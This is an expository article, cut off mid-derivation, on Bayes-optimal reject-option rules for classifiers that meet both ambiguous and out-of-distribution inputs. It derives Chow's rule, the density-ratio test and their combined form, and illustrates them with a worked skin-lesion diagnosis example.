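# Bayes-optimal rejection rules for classifiers that face both misclassification and novel-class inputs

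## Classifiers that may abstain and the two ways they fail

A classifier with a reject option either assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes or declines, leaving the case to a person or a further test. Engineers and statisticians have studied such classifiers since the 1950s because declining a case often does less harm than answering wrongly. A rejection rule specifies which inputs to decline, and it is Bayes-optimal if no other rule has a lower expected loss when all the relevant probabilities are known.

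Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin lesions into three diagnoses: mole, melanoma, and basal cell carcinoma, a common and slow-growing skin cancer. For a photograph of a dark, uneven lesion, the model outputs a probability of 0.60 for mole, 0.38 for melanoma, and 0.02 for basal cell carcinoma. If those probabilities are accurate, the label "mole" is wrong for two in five such photographs. For a photograph of a pink nodule, the model gives basal cell carcinoma a probability of 0.96, but the nodule is a Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive cancer that was absent from the training photographs. Every label the model can output is wrong, and the high probability does not reveal this because the three probabilities must add up to one even when none of the diagnoses applies.

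A clinic would want the model to decline to classify both photographs. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call the first case ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where the classes overlap in the measured features, or where the chosen family of models is too simple to capture the true relationship between features and classes. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novel inputs can come, for example, from situations missing from the training data, broken sensors or gradual change in the population.

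### Definitions

Let $x$ be an input and $\mathcal{Y}$ the finite set of labels. A familiar input (in-distribution, or ID) comes from the distribution $p_I(x,y)$ that supplied the training data, and its true label is in $\mathcal{Y}$. A novel input (out-of-distribution, or OOD) comes from another distribution, $p_O(x)$, and no label in $\mathcal{Y}$ is correct for it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a car shown to a network that classifies types of pet. This definition of novel inputs excludes those that look unusual but still have a correct label in $\mathcal{Y}$, such as a painting of a cat shown to a model trained on photographs of cats. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat such inputs separately, as covariate shift.

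In use, familiar and novel inputs arrive together. If $\pi$ is the novelty share, the fraction of inputs that are novel, then the density of all inputs is

$$p(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_I(x) + \pi\,p_O(x).$$

The two densities may overlap. For example, a pink nodule can be a basal cell carcinoma or a Merkel cell carcinoma, and the photograph alone may not be enough to tell which.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, describe a selective classifier as a pair $(h,c)$. The classifier $h$ outputs a label, and the selector $c(x)$ is the probability of accepting $x$ for prediction. This probability is nearly always 0 or 1, with fractions needed only for ties.

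Two functions of the input do most of the work in the theory. The conditional risk

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_I(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(y,h(x))\big]$$

is the expected loss of the prediction at $x$ if $x$ is familiar, where $\ell(y,h(x))$ is the loss from predicting $h(x)$ when the truth is $y$. If every error costs 1 and every correct label costs nothing (0/1 loss), $r(x)$ is one minus the probability of the predicted label, so it is 0.40 for the dark lesion and 0.04 for the pink nodule. The density ratio

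$$g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

compares how common inputs like $x$ are among novel inputs with how common they are among familiar ones. It is infinite where familiar inputs never occur.

Three quantities measure how well a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the fraction of familiar inputs accepted, the novel acceptance rate is the fraction of novel inputs accepted, and selective risk is the average loss on the familiar inputs accepted:

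$$\phi(c)=\int p_I(x)\,c(x)\,dx,\qquad \rho(c)=\int p_O(x)\,c(x)\,dx,\qquad R_S(h,c)=\frac{\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx}{\phi(c)}.$$

None of them depends on the novelty share $\pi$. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, count this as an advantage, because in practice $\pi$ is unknown and often changes over time. The fraction of all inputs accepted, $(1-\pi)\phi(c)+\pi\rho(c)$, does depend on $\pi$.

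Notation differs between papers, and some of the differences reverse the meaning. In every formula below, a high score favours rejection and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel. Xia and Bouganis reject when the score is low, and their mixing weight is the share of inputs that are familiar. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, use $r(x)=1$ to mean rejection. Their "false positive rate" is the fraction of familiar inputs rejected, while Franc and colleagues use the same term for the fraction of novel inputs accepted.

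### Chow's rule for familiar inputs

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, solved the case where every input is familiar ($\pi=0$), for machines reading characters degraded by poor printing and device noise. He assigned weights to the consequences of the system's decisions and minimised the expected total. He also considered a version without weights, which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. Later authors often cite his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections instead.

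In current notation, let $\varepsilon$ be the cost of rejecting an input. Chow's rule rejects $x$ when $r(x)>\varepsilon$ and accepts it when $r(x)<\varepsilon$. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,r(x)+(1-c(x))\,\varepsilon\big]=\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(r(x)-\varepsilon)\big].$$

Each input contributes a separate term to the last expectation, so the total is smallest when $c(x)=1$ wherever the bracket is negative and $c(x)=0$ wherever it is positive. Where it is zero, either choice gives the same total. The best label for an accepted input is the one with the lowest expected loss, and a classifier that always picks that label is a Bayes classifier.

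If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a referral to a dermatologist has a loss of 0.2, labelling the dark lesion has an expected loss of 0.40, and rejecting it reduces the expected loss to 0.20. The classifier should label a clear mole with a conditional risk of 0.02, because that risk is below the referral loss.

Losses like these can be hard to set, since a misdiagnosis and an hour of a specialist's time have no common unit. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) therefore studied two formulations that set limits instead. One maximises coverage subject to a ceiling on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk subject to a floor on coverage. They proved that both have a solution of the same form as Chow's: a Bayes classifier with a threshold on $r(x)$, plus a random choice at the threshold where ties require it. When all inputs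 come from known classes, a single score is therefore enough, and any score that ranks the inputs in the same order as $r$ will do.

For neural networks, the usual stand-in is softmax confidence (also called maximum softmax probability, or MSP), the largest class probability the network outputs. Under 0/1 loss, one minus this number estimates $r(x)$. However, the proof that Chow's rule is optimal assumes exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported that these worked better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images.

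### The Neyman-Pearson lemma for novel inputs

Deciding whether an input is familiar or novel, regardless of its label, is a case of a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved in 1933. As Heng and Soh state the lemma, among all decision rules with the same false rejection rate (here, the rate at which familiar inputs are rejected), the test that thresholds the ratio of the two densities has the lowest false acceptance rate. So the selector that accepts the fewest novel inputs at the required coverage is the one that accepts $x$ when $g(x)$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$, chosen to reach that coverage.

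To see why, let $c^*$ be this selector and $c$ any other whose coverage is at least as high. Where $p_O(x)<\gamma p_I(x)$, $c^*$ equals 1 and cannot be smaller than $c$. Where $p_O(x)>\gamma p_I(x)$, $c^*$ equals 0 and cannot be larger. The product inside the following integral is therefore never positive:

$$\int \big(c^*(x)-c(x)\big)\big(p_O(x)-\gamma\,p_I(x)\big)\,dx\;\le\;0.$$

Multiplying out gives $\rho(c^*)-\rho(c)\le\gamma\,(\phi(c^*)-\phi(c))$. Since $c$ has at least the coverage of $c^*$, the right-hand side is at most zero, so $c$ accepts at least as many novel inputs as $c^*$.

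The probability that an observed input $x$ is novel is $\pi g(x)/(1-\pi+\pi g(x))$. For any fixed $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1, this probability rises with $g(x)$, so changing the novelty share $\pi$ does not change how inputs rank by their probability of being novel. According to Franc and colleagues, existing novelty detectors all have this Neyman-Pearson goal, explicitly or implicitly. Researchers usually evaluate them by the ROC curve, which plots coverage against the novel acceptance rate and does not measure whether accepted familiar inputs are labelled correctly.

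### What each rule misses

The skin-lesion model can show how much this omission matters. Suppose that it receives only three kinds of photograph, with the following invented frequencies.

| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar inputs | Share of novel inputs | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mole | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Dark, uneven lesion | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Pink nodule | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 6 |

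With a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule rejects the dark lesions and accepts everything else. Its coverage is 85% and its selective risk is 2.4%, compared with 8.0% for a model that labels every photograph. But it accepts 97% of the novel inputs. A selector that rejected 15% of all photographs at random would have the same coverage but accept only 85% of the novel inputs.

At the same coverage, the density-ratio test rejects the pink nodules. It accepts only 10% of the novel inputs, but its selective risk is 8.7%. This is higher than the risk of labelling everything, because the test rejects familiar photographs that the model diagnoses well and accepts the dark lesions.

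The number of wrong labels depends on the novelty share $\pi$. With $\pi=0.1$, 225 of 1,000 photographs show pink nodules, and 90 of these are novel. The model mislabels all 90 and about 5 of the familiar ones, an error rate of 42%. Its error rate on the 138 dark lesions is 41%. Chow's rule rejects the dark lesions and accepts the pink nodules, although the model mislabels both about equally often.

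The formulas explain these results. Heng and Soh apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma to a different pair of hypotheses: the classifier's label is correct, or it is wrong. If all inputs are familiar, the densities of correctly and wrongly labelled inputs under 0/1 loss are proportional to $p_I(x)(1-r(x))$ and $p_I(x)\,r(x)$, respectively. Their ratio is $(1-r(x))/r(x)$ because $p_I(x)$ cancels, and thresholding this ratio is equivalent to Chow's rule. So both rules are likelihood-ratio tests. Chow's rule contains no term for how rare $x$ is among familiar inputs or how common it is among novel ones. The density ratio uses $p_I(x)$ only after summing over the labels, which removes all information about which label is likely.

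### How the joint problem arose

For years, separate groups of researchers studied the two failures and tested their methods on different benchmarks. Those studying misclassification used a single dataset and assumed that every test image belonged to a class seen in training. Those studying novelty detection added images from other datasets, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

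Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that detecting misclassifications and detecting novel-class inputs should be a single task, which they named unknown detection. In their example, a classifier of lions and tigers may also receive a leopard or an aeroplane, and it should have high confidence only for the lions and tigers it labels correctly. When they compared existing methods on the combined task, those that detected misclassifications well did poorly on novel images, and popular novelty detectors could make it harder to detect misclassifications.

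Xia and Bouganis preferred the name selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, or SCOD, to stress that the goal is the classifier's predictions. They pointed out that rejecting a familiar image does no harm if its label would have been wrong. Novelty detection separates novel inputs from all familiar ones, while SCOD separates correctly labelled familiar inputs from everything else. A method that is better at novelty detection can therefore be worse at SCOD. In one of their experiments, a detector called Energy, which uses the network's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities, beat softmax confidence at telling novel images from familiar ones. It did so by moving the scores of misclassified familiar images closer to those of correctly classified ones, and it was worse at SCOD. SCOD's grouping of inputs is also called unified open-set recognition,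 after open-set recognition, an older term for classification when some test inputs belong to classes missing from training.

These early treatments were empirical. In July 2023, Franc and colleagues wrote that the field still had no formal definition of an optimal selective classifier for mixed inputs, and that two of its most common metrics often ranked the same methods in opposite orders. They defined one and derived the optimal selector for known distributions. Narasimhan and colleagues, at Google Research, did the same that month from a slightly different starting point. Both groups derived a rule that rejects $x$ when $r(x)+\mu\,g(x)$ exceeds a threshold, where the trade-off weight $\mu$ depends on the penalties or limits imposed. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when accepting a novel input carries no penalty, because $\mu$ is then zero, and to the density-ratio test when misclassification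 has no weight.

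## The optimal rule when each outcome has a cost

Chow's rule accepted the pink nodules and the density-ratio test accepted the dark lesions because each accounts for only one kind of failure. A rule that handles both needs a loss for every possible outcome. There are four, since the input is either familiar or novel and the classifier either labels it or rejects it. In 2023, Franc and colleagues assigned the losses as follows.

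| | Classifier outputs label $\hat y$ | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input with true label $y$ | $\ell(y,\hat y)$ | $\varepsilon_1$ |
| Novel input | $\varepsilon_2$ | $\varepsilon_3$ |

The loss $\ell$ is the one in the definition of conditional risk. It can be 0/1 loss or a loss that treats some errors as worse than others, such as absolute error when the labels are numbers. The other three losses can be any non-negative numbers as long as $\varepsilon_2 > \varepsilon_3$, so that labelling a novel input is worse than rejecting it.

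In the clinic, $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss from referring a patient whose lesion is one of the model's three diagnoses. For a patient with Merkel cell carcinoma, $\varepsilon_2$ is the loss from giving one of those diagnoses, and $\varepsilon_3$ is the loss from referring the patient. A clinic that worries only about unnecessary referrals would choose $\varepsilon_3=0$. One that counts the dermatologist's time would choose $\varepsilon_3=\varepsilon_1$, because the appointment takes equally long in both cases.

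Older loss tables have only the top row. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, developed the statistics for a Norwegian system that read symbols from scanned maps. He set a loss of 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one and $c$ for a decision he called "doubt". His table had no entry for outliers, which were shapes the scanning equipment sometimes produced that belonged to none of the classes. He explained how to filter them out in a separate chapter.

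### Deriving the rule one input at a time

The expected loss over all inputs is an integral to which each $x$ makes its own contribution. Minimising the total therefore means choosing the cheapest action at each $x$ separately. Familiar inputs occur at $x$ with density $(1-\pi)p_I(x)$ and novel ones with density $\pi p_O(x)$. Accepting $x$ and giving it the label $\hat y$ contributes

$$A(x,\hat y)=(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_I(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(y,\hat y)\big]+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2,$$

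and rejecting it contributes

$$B(x)=(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3.$$

The label $\hat y$ appears only in the first term of $A$, because the penalty for labeling a novel input is $\varepsilon_2$ whatever the label. The best label is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss on familiar inputs at $x$, which is the label the ordinary Bayes classifier outputs. Novel inputs affect only whether the classifier should answer, so an engineer can train it on familiar data as usual and design the selector afterwards.

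With the Bayes label, the expectation in $A$ equals $r(x)$. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x)+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2\;\le\;(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3.$$

Moving both novel terms to the left and dividing by $(1-\pi)p_I(x)$ gives the rule that Franc and colleagues state as their Theorem 1: accept $x$ when

$$r(x)+(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1.$$

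The factor in front of $g(x)$ is the trade-off weight $\mu$. The division requires $\pi<1$ and $p_I(x)>0$. Where $p_I(x)=0$, familiar inputs never occur, so labelling has cost $\varepsilon_2$, rejecting has the smaller cost $\varepsilon_3$, and rejecting is best. Setting $g(x)=\infty$ there gives the same decision. If the two sides of the rule are equal, both actions have the same expected loss, so the selector never needs to choose at random.

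The quantity $\pi g(x)/(1-\pi)$ is the odds that $x$ is novel, or the number of novel inputs like $x$ for every familiar one. The rule multiplies these odds by the extra loss from labelling a novel input, then adds the risk of giving a familiar input the wrong label. The classifier should label $x$ only if the sum is no more than the loss from rejecting a familiar input. For example, if one novel input arrives for every nine familiar ones that look the same, the rule adds a ninth of the extra loss to the risk of a wrong label.

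The table has three new losses, but the rule depends only on $\varepsilon_1$ and the difference $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3$. Adding the same amount to $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ therefore changes the total loss without changing any decision.

Returning to the skin-lesion model, suppose that $\varepsilon_1=0.2$, $\varepsilon_2=1$, $\varepsilon_3=0$ and $\pi=0.1$. The weight is $\mu=0.1/0.9\approx0.111$. The scores are 0.03 for clear moles, 0.42 for dark lesions and 0.71 for pink nodules, so the rule labels the moles and rejects everything else. For 1,000 photographs, the expected losses are:

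| Rule | Kinds rejected | Photographs rejected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | none | 0 | 172 |
| Chow's rule | dark lesions | 138 | 142 |
| Density-ratio test | pink nodules | 225 | 104 |
| Optimal rule | dark lesions and pink nodules | 363 | 74 |

The optimal rule rejects more than a third of the photographs and has a loss of 74. Referring 270 patients whose lesions are among the three diagnoses accounts for 54 of this, and mistakes on photographs that look like clear moles account for the other 20. Rejecting every photograph would give a loss of 180.

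### The same rule with two costs

Narasimhan and colleagues reached this rule from an objective with two constants, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1. (They have nothing to do with the selector $c(x)$.) They use 0/1 loss. With coverage $\phi(c)$ and novel acceptance rate $\rho(c)$ as defined earlier, the quantity to minimise is

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx\;+\;c_{\text{in}}\,\big(1-\phi(c)\big)\;+\;c_{\text{out}}\,\rho(c).$$

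The integral is the rate of wrong labels among familiar inputs, counting only those the selector accepts. The next term charges for familiar inputs that the selector rejects, and the last for novel inputs that it accepts. Rejecting a novel input is free. According to their Lemma 3.1, the optimal rule rejects $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,r(x)+c_{\text{out}}\,g(x)>c_{\text{in}}.$$

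It also rejects any $x$ that never occurs among familiar inputs, and it gives accepted inputs their most probable label.

The proof again compares the expected losses of the two actions at a single input. Narasimhan and colleagues write both losses relative to an artificial distribution in which half the inputs are familiar and half are novel. The density of this distribution cancels in the comparison, so the proof does not assume that familiar and novel inputs are equally common in practice.

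To convert one notation into the other, divide the inequality by $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ and match the terms:

$$\varepsilon_1=\frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}},\qquad \mu=(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}}.$$

Solving for the two constants gives

$$c_{\text{in}}=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{1+\varepsilon_1+\mu},\qquad c_{\text{out}}=\frac{\mu}{1+\varepsilon_1+\mu}.$$

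The clinic's losses correspond to $c_{\text{in}}\approx0.153$ and $c_{\text{out}}\approx0.085$.

The second form of the rule omits the novelty share because the objective uses rates within each group, which do not depend on how often each group arrives. The constant $c_{\text{out}}$ has to account for the novelty share instead. Suppose a clinic keeps $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ at these values while the novelty share falls from 10% to 1%. The weight $\mu$ stays at 0.111, but it now corresponds to a loss of 11 for each novel input labelled, instead of the intended 1. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore describe the constants as dependent on the distribution and calculate them from the novelty share and a limit on the number of rejections.

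Lemma 3.1 also gives the rule as a confidence threshold that varies with the input. Under 0/1 loss, the classifier should answer only if its largest class probability is at least $1-\varepsilon_1+\mu g(x)$. In the clinic example, this threshold is 0.81 for a clear mole, 0.82 for a dark lesion and 1.47 for a pink nodule. No probability can exceed 1, so the model should always reject pink nodules.

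### Chow's rule and the density-ratio test as extremes

When $c_{\text{out}}=0$, accepting a novel input costs nothing and the rule rejects if

$$r(x)>\frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1-c_{\text{in}}}.$$

This is Chow's rule, and a rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to $c_{\text{in}}=1/6$. The four-entry loss table also gives Chow's rule when $\pi=0$, because the bottom row then never applies.

At the opposite extreme, $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ with $c_{\text{in}}<1$. Wrong labels on familiar inputs have no weight, and what remains is the density-ratio test

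$$g(x)>\frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1-c_{\text{in}}}.$$

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same test for benchmarks that measure only the detection of novel inputs, which may come from a new class, a corruption of the images or a different domain. The test is optimal for any metric that depends on the score only through the ROC curve. Correct labels earn no reward under this objective, so every classifier is equally good.

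In Franc and colleagues' form, the conditional risk always has a weight of 1, so under 0/1 loss the rule approaches the density-ratio test only in the limit where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3$ are both very large. For example, let $\varepsilon_1=20$ and $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3=100$, with $\pi=0.1$. The rule accepts an input whose label is certain to be right if $g(x)$ is at most 1.80, and one whose label is certain to be wrong if $g(x)$ is at most 1.71. The risk of misclassification hardly affects the decision because its weight is so small compared with the other costs.

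In one special case, the joint rule is itself an example of Chow's rule. As *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out, the right score for Chow's rule under 0/1 loss is the probability of error, and measures such as entropy, which describe how spread out the class probabilities are, do not replace it. Suppose that all rejections cost the same ($\varepsilon_3=\varepsilon_1$) and that labelling a novel input costs 1, like any other wrong label. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is novel. The optimal rule then rejects when

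$$\eta(x)+\big(1-\eta(x)\big)\,r(x)>\varepsilon_1.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the label is wrong for either reason. Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on $\eta(x)$. At $\pi=0.1$ it is almost the same for pink nodules and dark lesions, so with these losses there is no reason to accept one kind and reject the other.

### Four inputs

A small example shows whether the sum matters in practice or whether applying Chow's rule and a density-ratio test one after the other would do as well. The losses stay at $\varepsilon_1=0.2$, $\varepsilon_2=1$ and $\varepsilon_3=0$, and the novelty share stays at $\pi=0.1$. If $g(x)=0$, the optimal rule accepts inputs with $r(x)\le0.2$. If $r(x)=0$, it accepts inputs with $g(x)\le0.2/0.111=1.8$. These are the natural cut-offs for two separate tests.

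| Input | $r$ | $g$ | Passes $r\le0.2$ | Passes $g\le1.8$ | $r+0.111\,g$ | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | yes | yes | 0.106 | accept |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | yes | no | 0.272 | reject |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | no | yes | 0.250 | reject |
| D | 0.15 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.261 | reject |

The separate tests give the right decision on A, B and C. Input D passes both, but the optimal rule rejects it because its ambiguity and its chance of being novel together justify rejection, though neither would alone. Out of 100 inputs like D, 90 are familiar and 10 are novel. Labelling all of them produces 13.5 wrong labels on the familiar inputs and 10 on the novel ones, for a loss of 23.5. Rejecting all of them gives a loss of 0.2 for each familiar input, or 18 in total.

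No pair of separate cut-offs on $r$ and $g$ can reproduce the optimal rule on every input. The optimal rule accepts an input with $r=0.19$ and $g=0$, whose score is 0.19, and another with $r=0$ and $g=1.7$. To accept both, the cut-offs must be at least 0.19 and 1.7, but they then also accept D, which the optimal rule rejects. Requiring $r\le0.1$ instead would give the right decision on all four earlier inputs, but it would reject the input with $r=0.19$.

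On a graph of $g$ against $r$, the optimal rule accepts the inputs in a triangle with corners at $(r,g) = (0,0)$, $(0.2,0)$ and $(0,1.8)$. Two separate tests with cut-offs of $r = 0.2$ and $g = 1.8$ accept a rectangle that contains this triangle, so they never reject an input that the optimal rule would accept. Their mistakes are to accept inputs in the other half of the rectangle, where both reasons for doubt are moderately strong. At the corner $(0.2,1.8)$, the score is 0.4, twice the rejection cost.

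This matters more when more inputs fall in that half. If familiar and novel inputs never look alike, $g(x)$ is either zero or infinite, so the region is empty. It is then optimal to use two separate tests, one that rejects every novel input and Chow's rule for the rest. The skin-lesion model does have overlapping densities, but each of its three kinds of photograph either fails one of the tests or is unlikely to be either misclassified or novel, so the separate tests would still match the optimal rule.

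### How much depends on the novelty share

The novelty share $\pi$ affects the decision as strongly as the losses do, but it is a property of the inputs, whereas the person who deploys the classifier sets the losses. The rule rejects an input when its score exceeds 0.2. With the losses unchanged, the scores of the four inputs vary with $\pi$ as follows.

| $\pi$ | $\mu$ | A | B | C | D | Largest $g$ accepted when $r=0$ |
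|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.150 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 19.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.155 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.272 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.217 | 0.717 | 0.250 | 0.483 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 2.050 | 0.250 | 1.150 | 0.2 |

The rule starts to reject D when the novelty share passes 4.8%, B at 7.0% and A at 23.1%. It also rejects C, but the share doesn't affect that decision because no novel input looks like C. When half of all inputs are novel, the rule rejects even A, although A has a 95% chance of a correct label if familiar and is twice as common among familiar inputs as among novel ones.

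The order of the inputs also changes. D scores higher than B when 5% of inputs are novel but lower when 10% are, and the two switch places when one input in eleven is novel. In pure novelty detection, moving the threshold can correct for a wrong $\pi$ because $\pi$ does not affect the ranking. In the joint problem, a wrong $\pi$ gives the wrong weight $\mu$, and moving the threshold cannot in general repair the ranking.

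For the clinic, the optimal rule rejects pink nodules only if the novelty share is above 2.6%. If the designer assumes 1% when the true share is 10%, the model labels the pink nodules and makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. Its expected loss is then 142 per 1,000 photographs, nearly twice the lowest possible.

Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that companies running a classifier in production may be able to estimate $\pi$, the share of novel inputs, by inspecting logged inputs. The estimate does not need to be more precise than the losses, because $\pi$ enters only through the product $(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\pi/(1-\pi)$. Overestimating the odds of novelty by a factor of two therefore has the same effect as overestimating the extra loss from labelling a novel input by the same factor.

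### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that $r(x)$, $g(x)$ and $\pi$ are known exactly. Hjort, whose opening chapters also assume known densities, called the resulting rules "Platonian ideals to aim at" when one approximates them from data. The theorem shows which quantities to estimate and how to combine them, but it gives no guarantee for a rule built from poor estimates. Underestimating $g(x)$ by a factor of ten has the same effect at $x$ as setting the weight $\mu$ too low by the same factor.

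The optimal rule also assumes the losses are known, although they often lack a common unit, as in Chow's problem. As an alternative, Franc and colleagues replace $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ with limits on how often the selector may reject familiar inputs and accept novel ones.

The table's $\varepsilon_1$ can depend on $x$ without changing the derivation, for example if rejection has a higher loss for patients who live far from a specialist. If $\varepsilon_2$ depends on the label, however, the ordinary Bayes classifier is no longer optimal, because the best label now depends on the probability that the input is novel. Suppose the loss is 2 for calling a novel growth a mole, but 1 for calling it basal cell carcinoma because the patient at least has it removed. Where the odds of novelty are one to nine, the label "mole" carries an extra expected loss of $1/9$, so the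 model should choose it over "basal cell carcinoma" only if it is more probable by at least 0.111.

The derivation treats each input separately, so it cannot account for a fixed number of appointments, where referring one patient makes another wait. It also assumes a single rejection action. If a clinic could either order a second photograph or send tissue to a pathologist, the table would need a column for each option, and the model would have to compare the expected losses of all the actions at each input.

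## The optimal rule when errors are limited instead of priced

The rule from the previous section requires losses in a common unit, which Franc and colleagues consider difficult to provide in practice. The problem is clearest when the labels are numbers. A model that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray has a loss measured in years, and nobody can say how many years of error are as bad as assigning an age to a foot X-ray.

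Limits can be set without putting a number on the harm of each error. A hospital that cannot quantify the harm of a missed Merkel cell carcinoma may still be able to require that the model accept at least 80% of familiar cases and at most 20% of novel ones. Within those limits, the model should make as few errors as possible.

### Four formulations

In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues proposed two problems of this kind. Both minimise selective risk $R_S$ subject to a floor on coverage, $\phi(c)\ge\phi_{\min}$. One adds a ceiling on the novel acceptance rate, $\rho(c)\le\rho_{\max}$. The other adds a floor on precision, the fraction of accepted inputs that are familiar:

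$$\kappa(c)=\frac{(1-\pi)\,\phi(c)}{(1-\pi)\,\phi(c)+\pi\,\rho(c)}\ge\kappa_{\min}.$$

Xia and Bouganis had earlier kept the floor on coverage but put novel acceptance into the objective, weighted against selective risk by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They used 0/1 loss, and Franc and colleagues extended the problem to other losses in 2024. Narasimhan and colleagues limited the total number of rejections, which suits a clinic with a fixed number of appointments. Franc and colleagues restate this problem with the same objective as Xia and Bouganis and a floor $b$ on the fraction of all inputs accepted.

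| Formulation | Minimise | Subject to | Requires $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and novel acceptance | $R_S$ | $\phi\ge\phi_{\min}$, $\rho\le\rho_{\max}$ | no |
| Coverage and precision | $R_S$ | $\phi\ge\phi_{\min}$, $\kappa\ge\kappa_{\min}$ | yes |
| Rejection budget | $(1-\alpha)R_S+\alpha\rho$ | $(1-\pi)\phi+\pi\rho\ge b$ | yes |
| Weighted sum | $(1-\alpha)R_S+\alpha\rho$ | $\phi\ge\phi_{\min}$ | no |

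The formulations with $\alpha$ avoid only some of the pricing, since adding $R_S$ to $\rho$ still assumes that the two have comparable units.

As with priced outcomes, the Bayes classifier is optimal in all four problems because the choice of label affects only $R_S$. We therefore only need to find the selector. The results below also hold for a suboptimal classifier, such as a trained network, as long as $r(x)$ is the conditional risk of that classifier's predictions.

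### Deriving the weight for the weighted sum

Minimising $(1-\alpha)R_S+\alpha\rho$ subject to $\phi\ge\phi_{\min}$, with $\alpha<1$, is difficult because $R_S$ is a ratio whose denominator, the coverage, depends on the selector. A scaling argument removes this difficulty.

If a selector $c$ has more coverage than it needs, then $\phi(c)=a\,\phi_{\min}$ for some $a>1$. The selector $c/a$ accepts every input with $1/a$ of the probability that $c$ does, so its coverage is exactly $\phi_{\min}$. The number of accepted familiar inputs and the total loss on them both fall by the factor $a$, so the selective risk stays the same. The novel acceptance rate falls from $\rho(c)$ to $\rho(c)/a$. Replacing $c$ with $c/a$ therefore cannot raise the objective, so at least one optimal selector has coverage exactly $\phi_{\min}$.

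A lemma in the 2023 paper uses the same scaling but also divides $R_S$ by $a$, and concludes that every optimal selector with positive selective risk has the minimum coverage. This conclusion is too strong because, for example, selective risk is the same at every coverage when all inputs have the same conditional risk. The derivation requires only that one optimal selector has the minimum coverage.

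With the coverage fixed at $\phi_{\min}$, the objective is linear in $c$:

$$J(c)=\int\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{\phi_{\min}}\,p_I(x)\,r(x)+\alpha\,p_O(x)\Big]c(x)\,dx.$$

To enforce the constraint, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, a price for coverage, and minimise

$$J(c)-\nu\Big(\int p_I(x)\,c(x)\,dx-\phi_{\min}\Big).$$

Each input now makes a separate contribution, as it did when every outcome had a cost. Accepting $x$ lowers the total when

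$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\phi_{\min}}\,p_I(x)\,r(x)+\alpha\,p_O(x)-\nu\,p_I(x)<0.$$

Multiplying by $\phi_{\min}$ and dividing by $(1-\alpha)\,p_I(x)$ gives the rule in Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper, which accepts $x$ when

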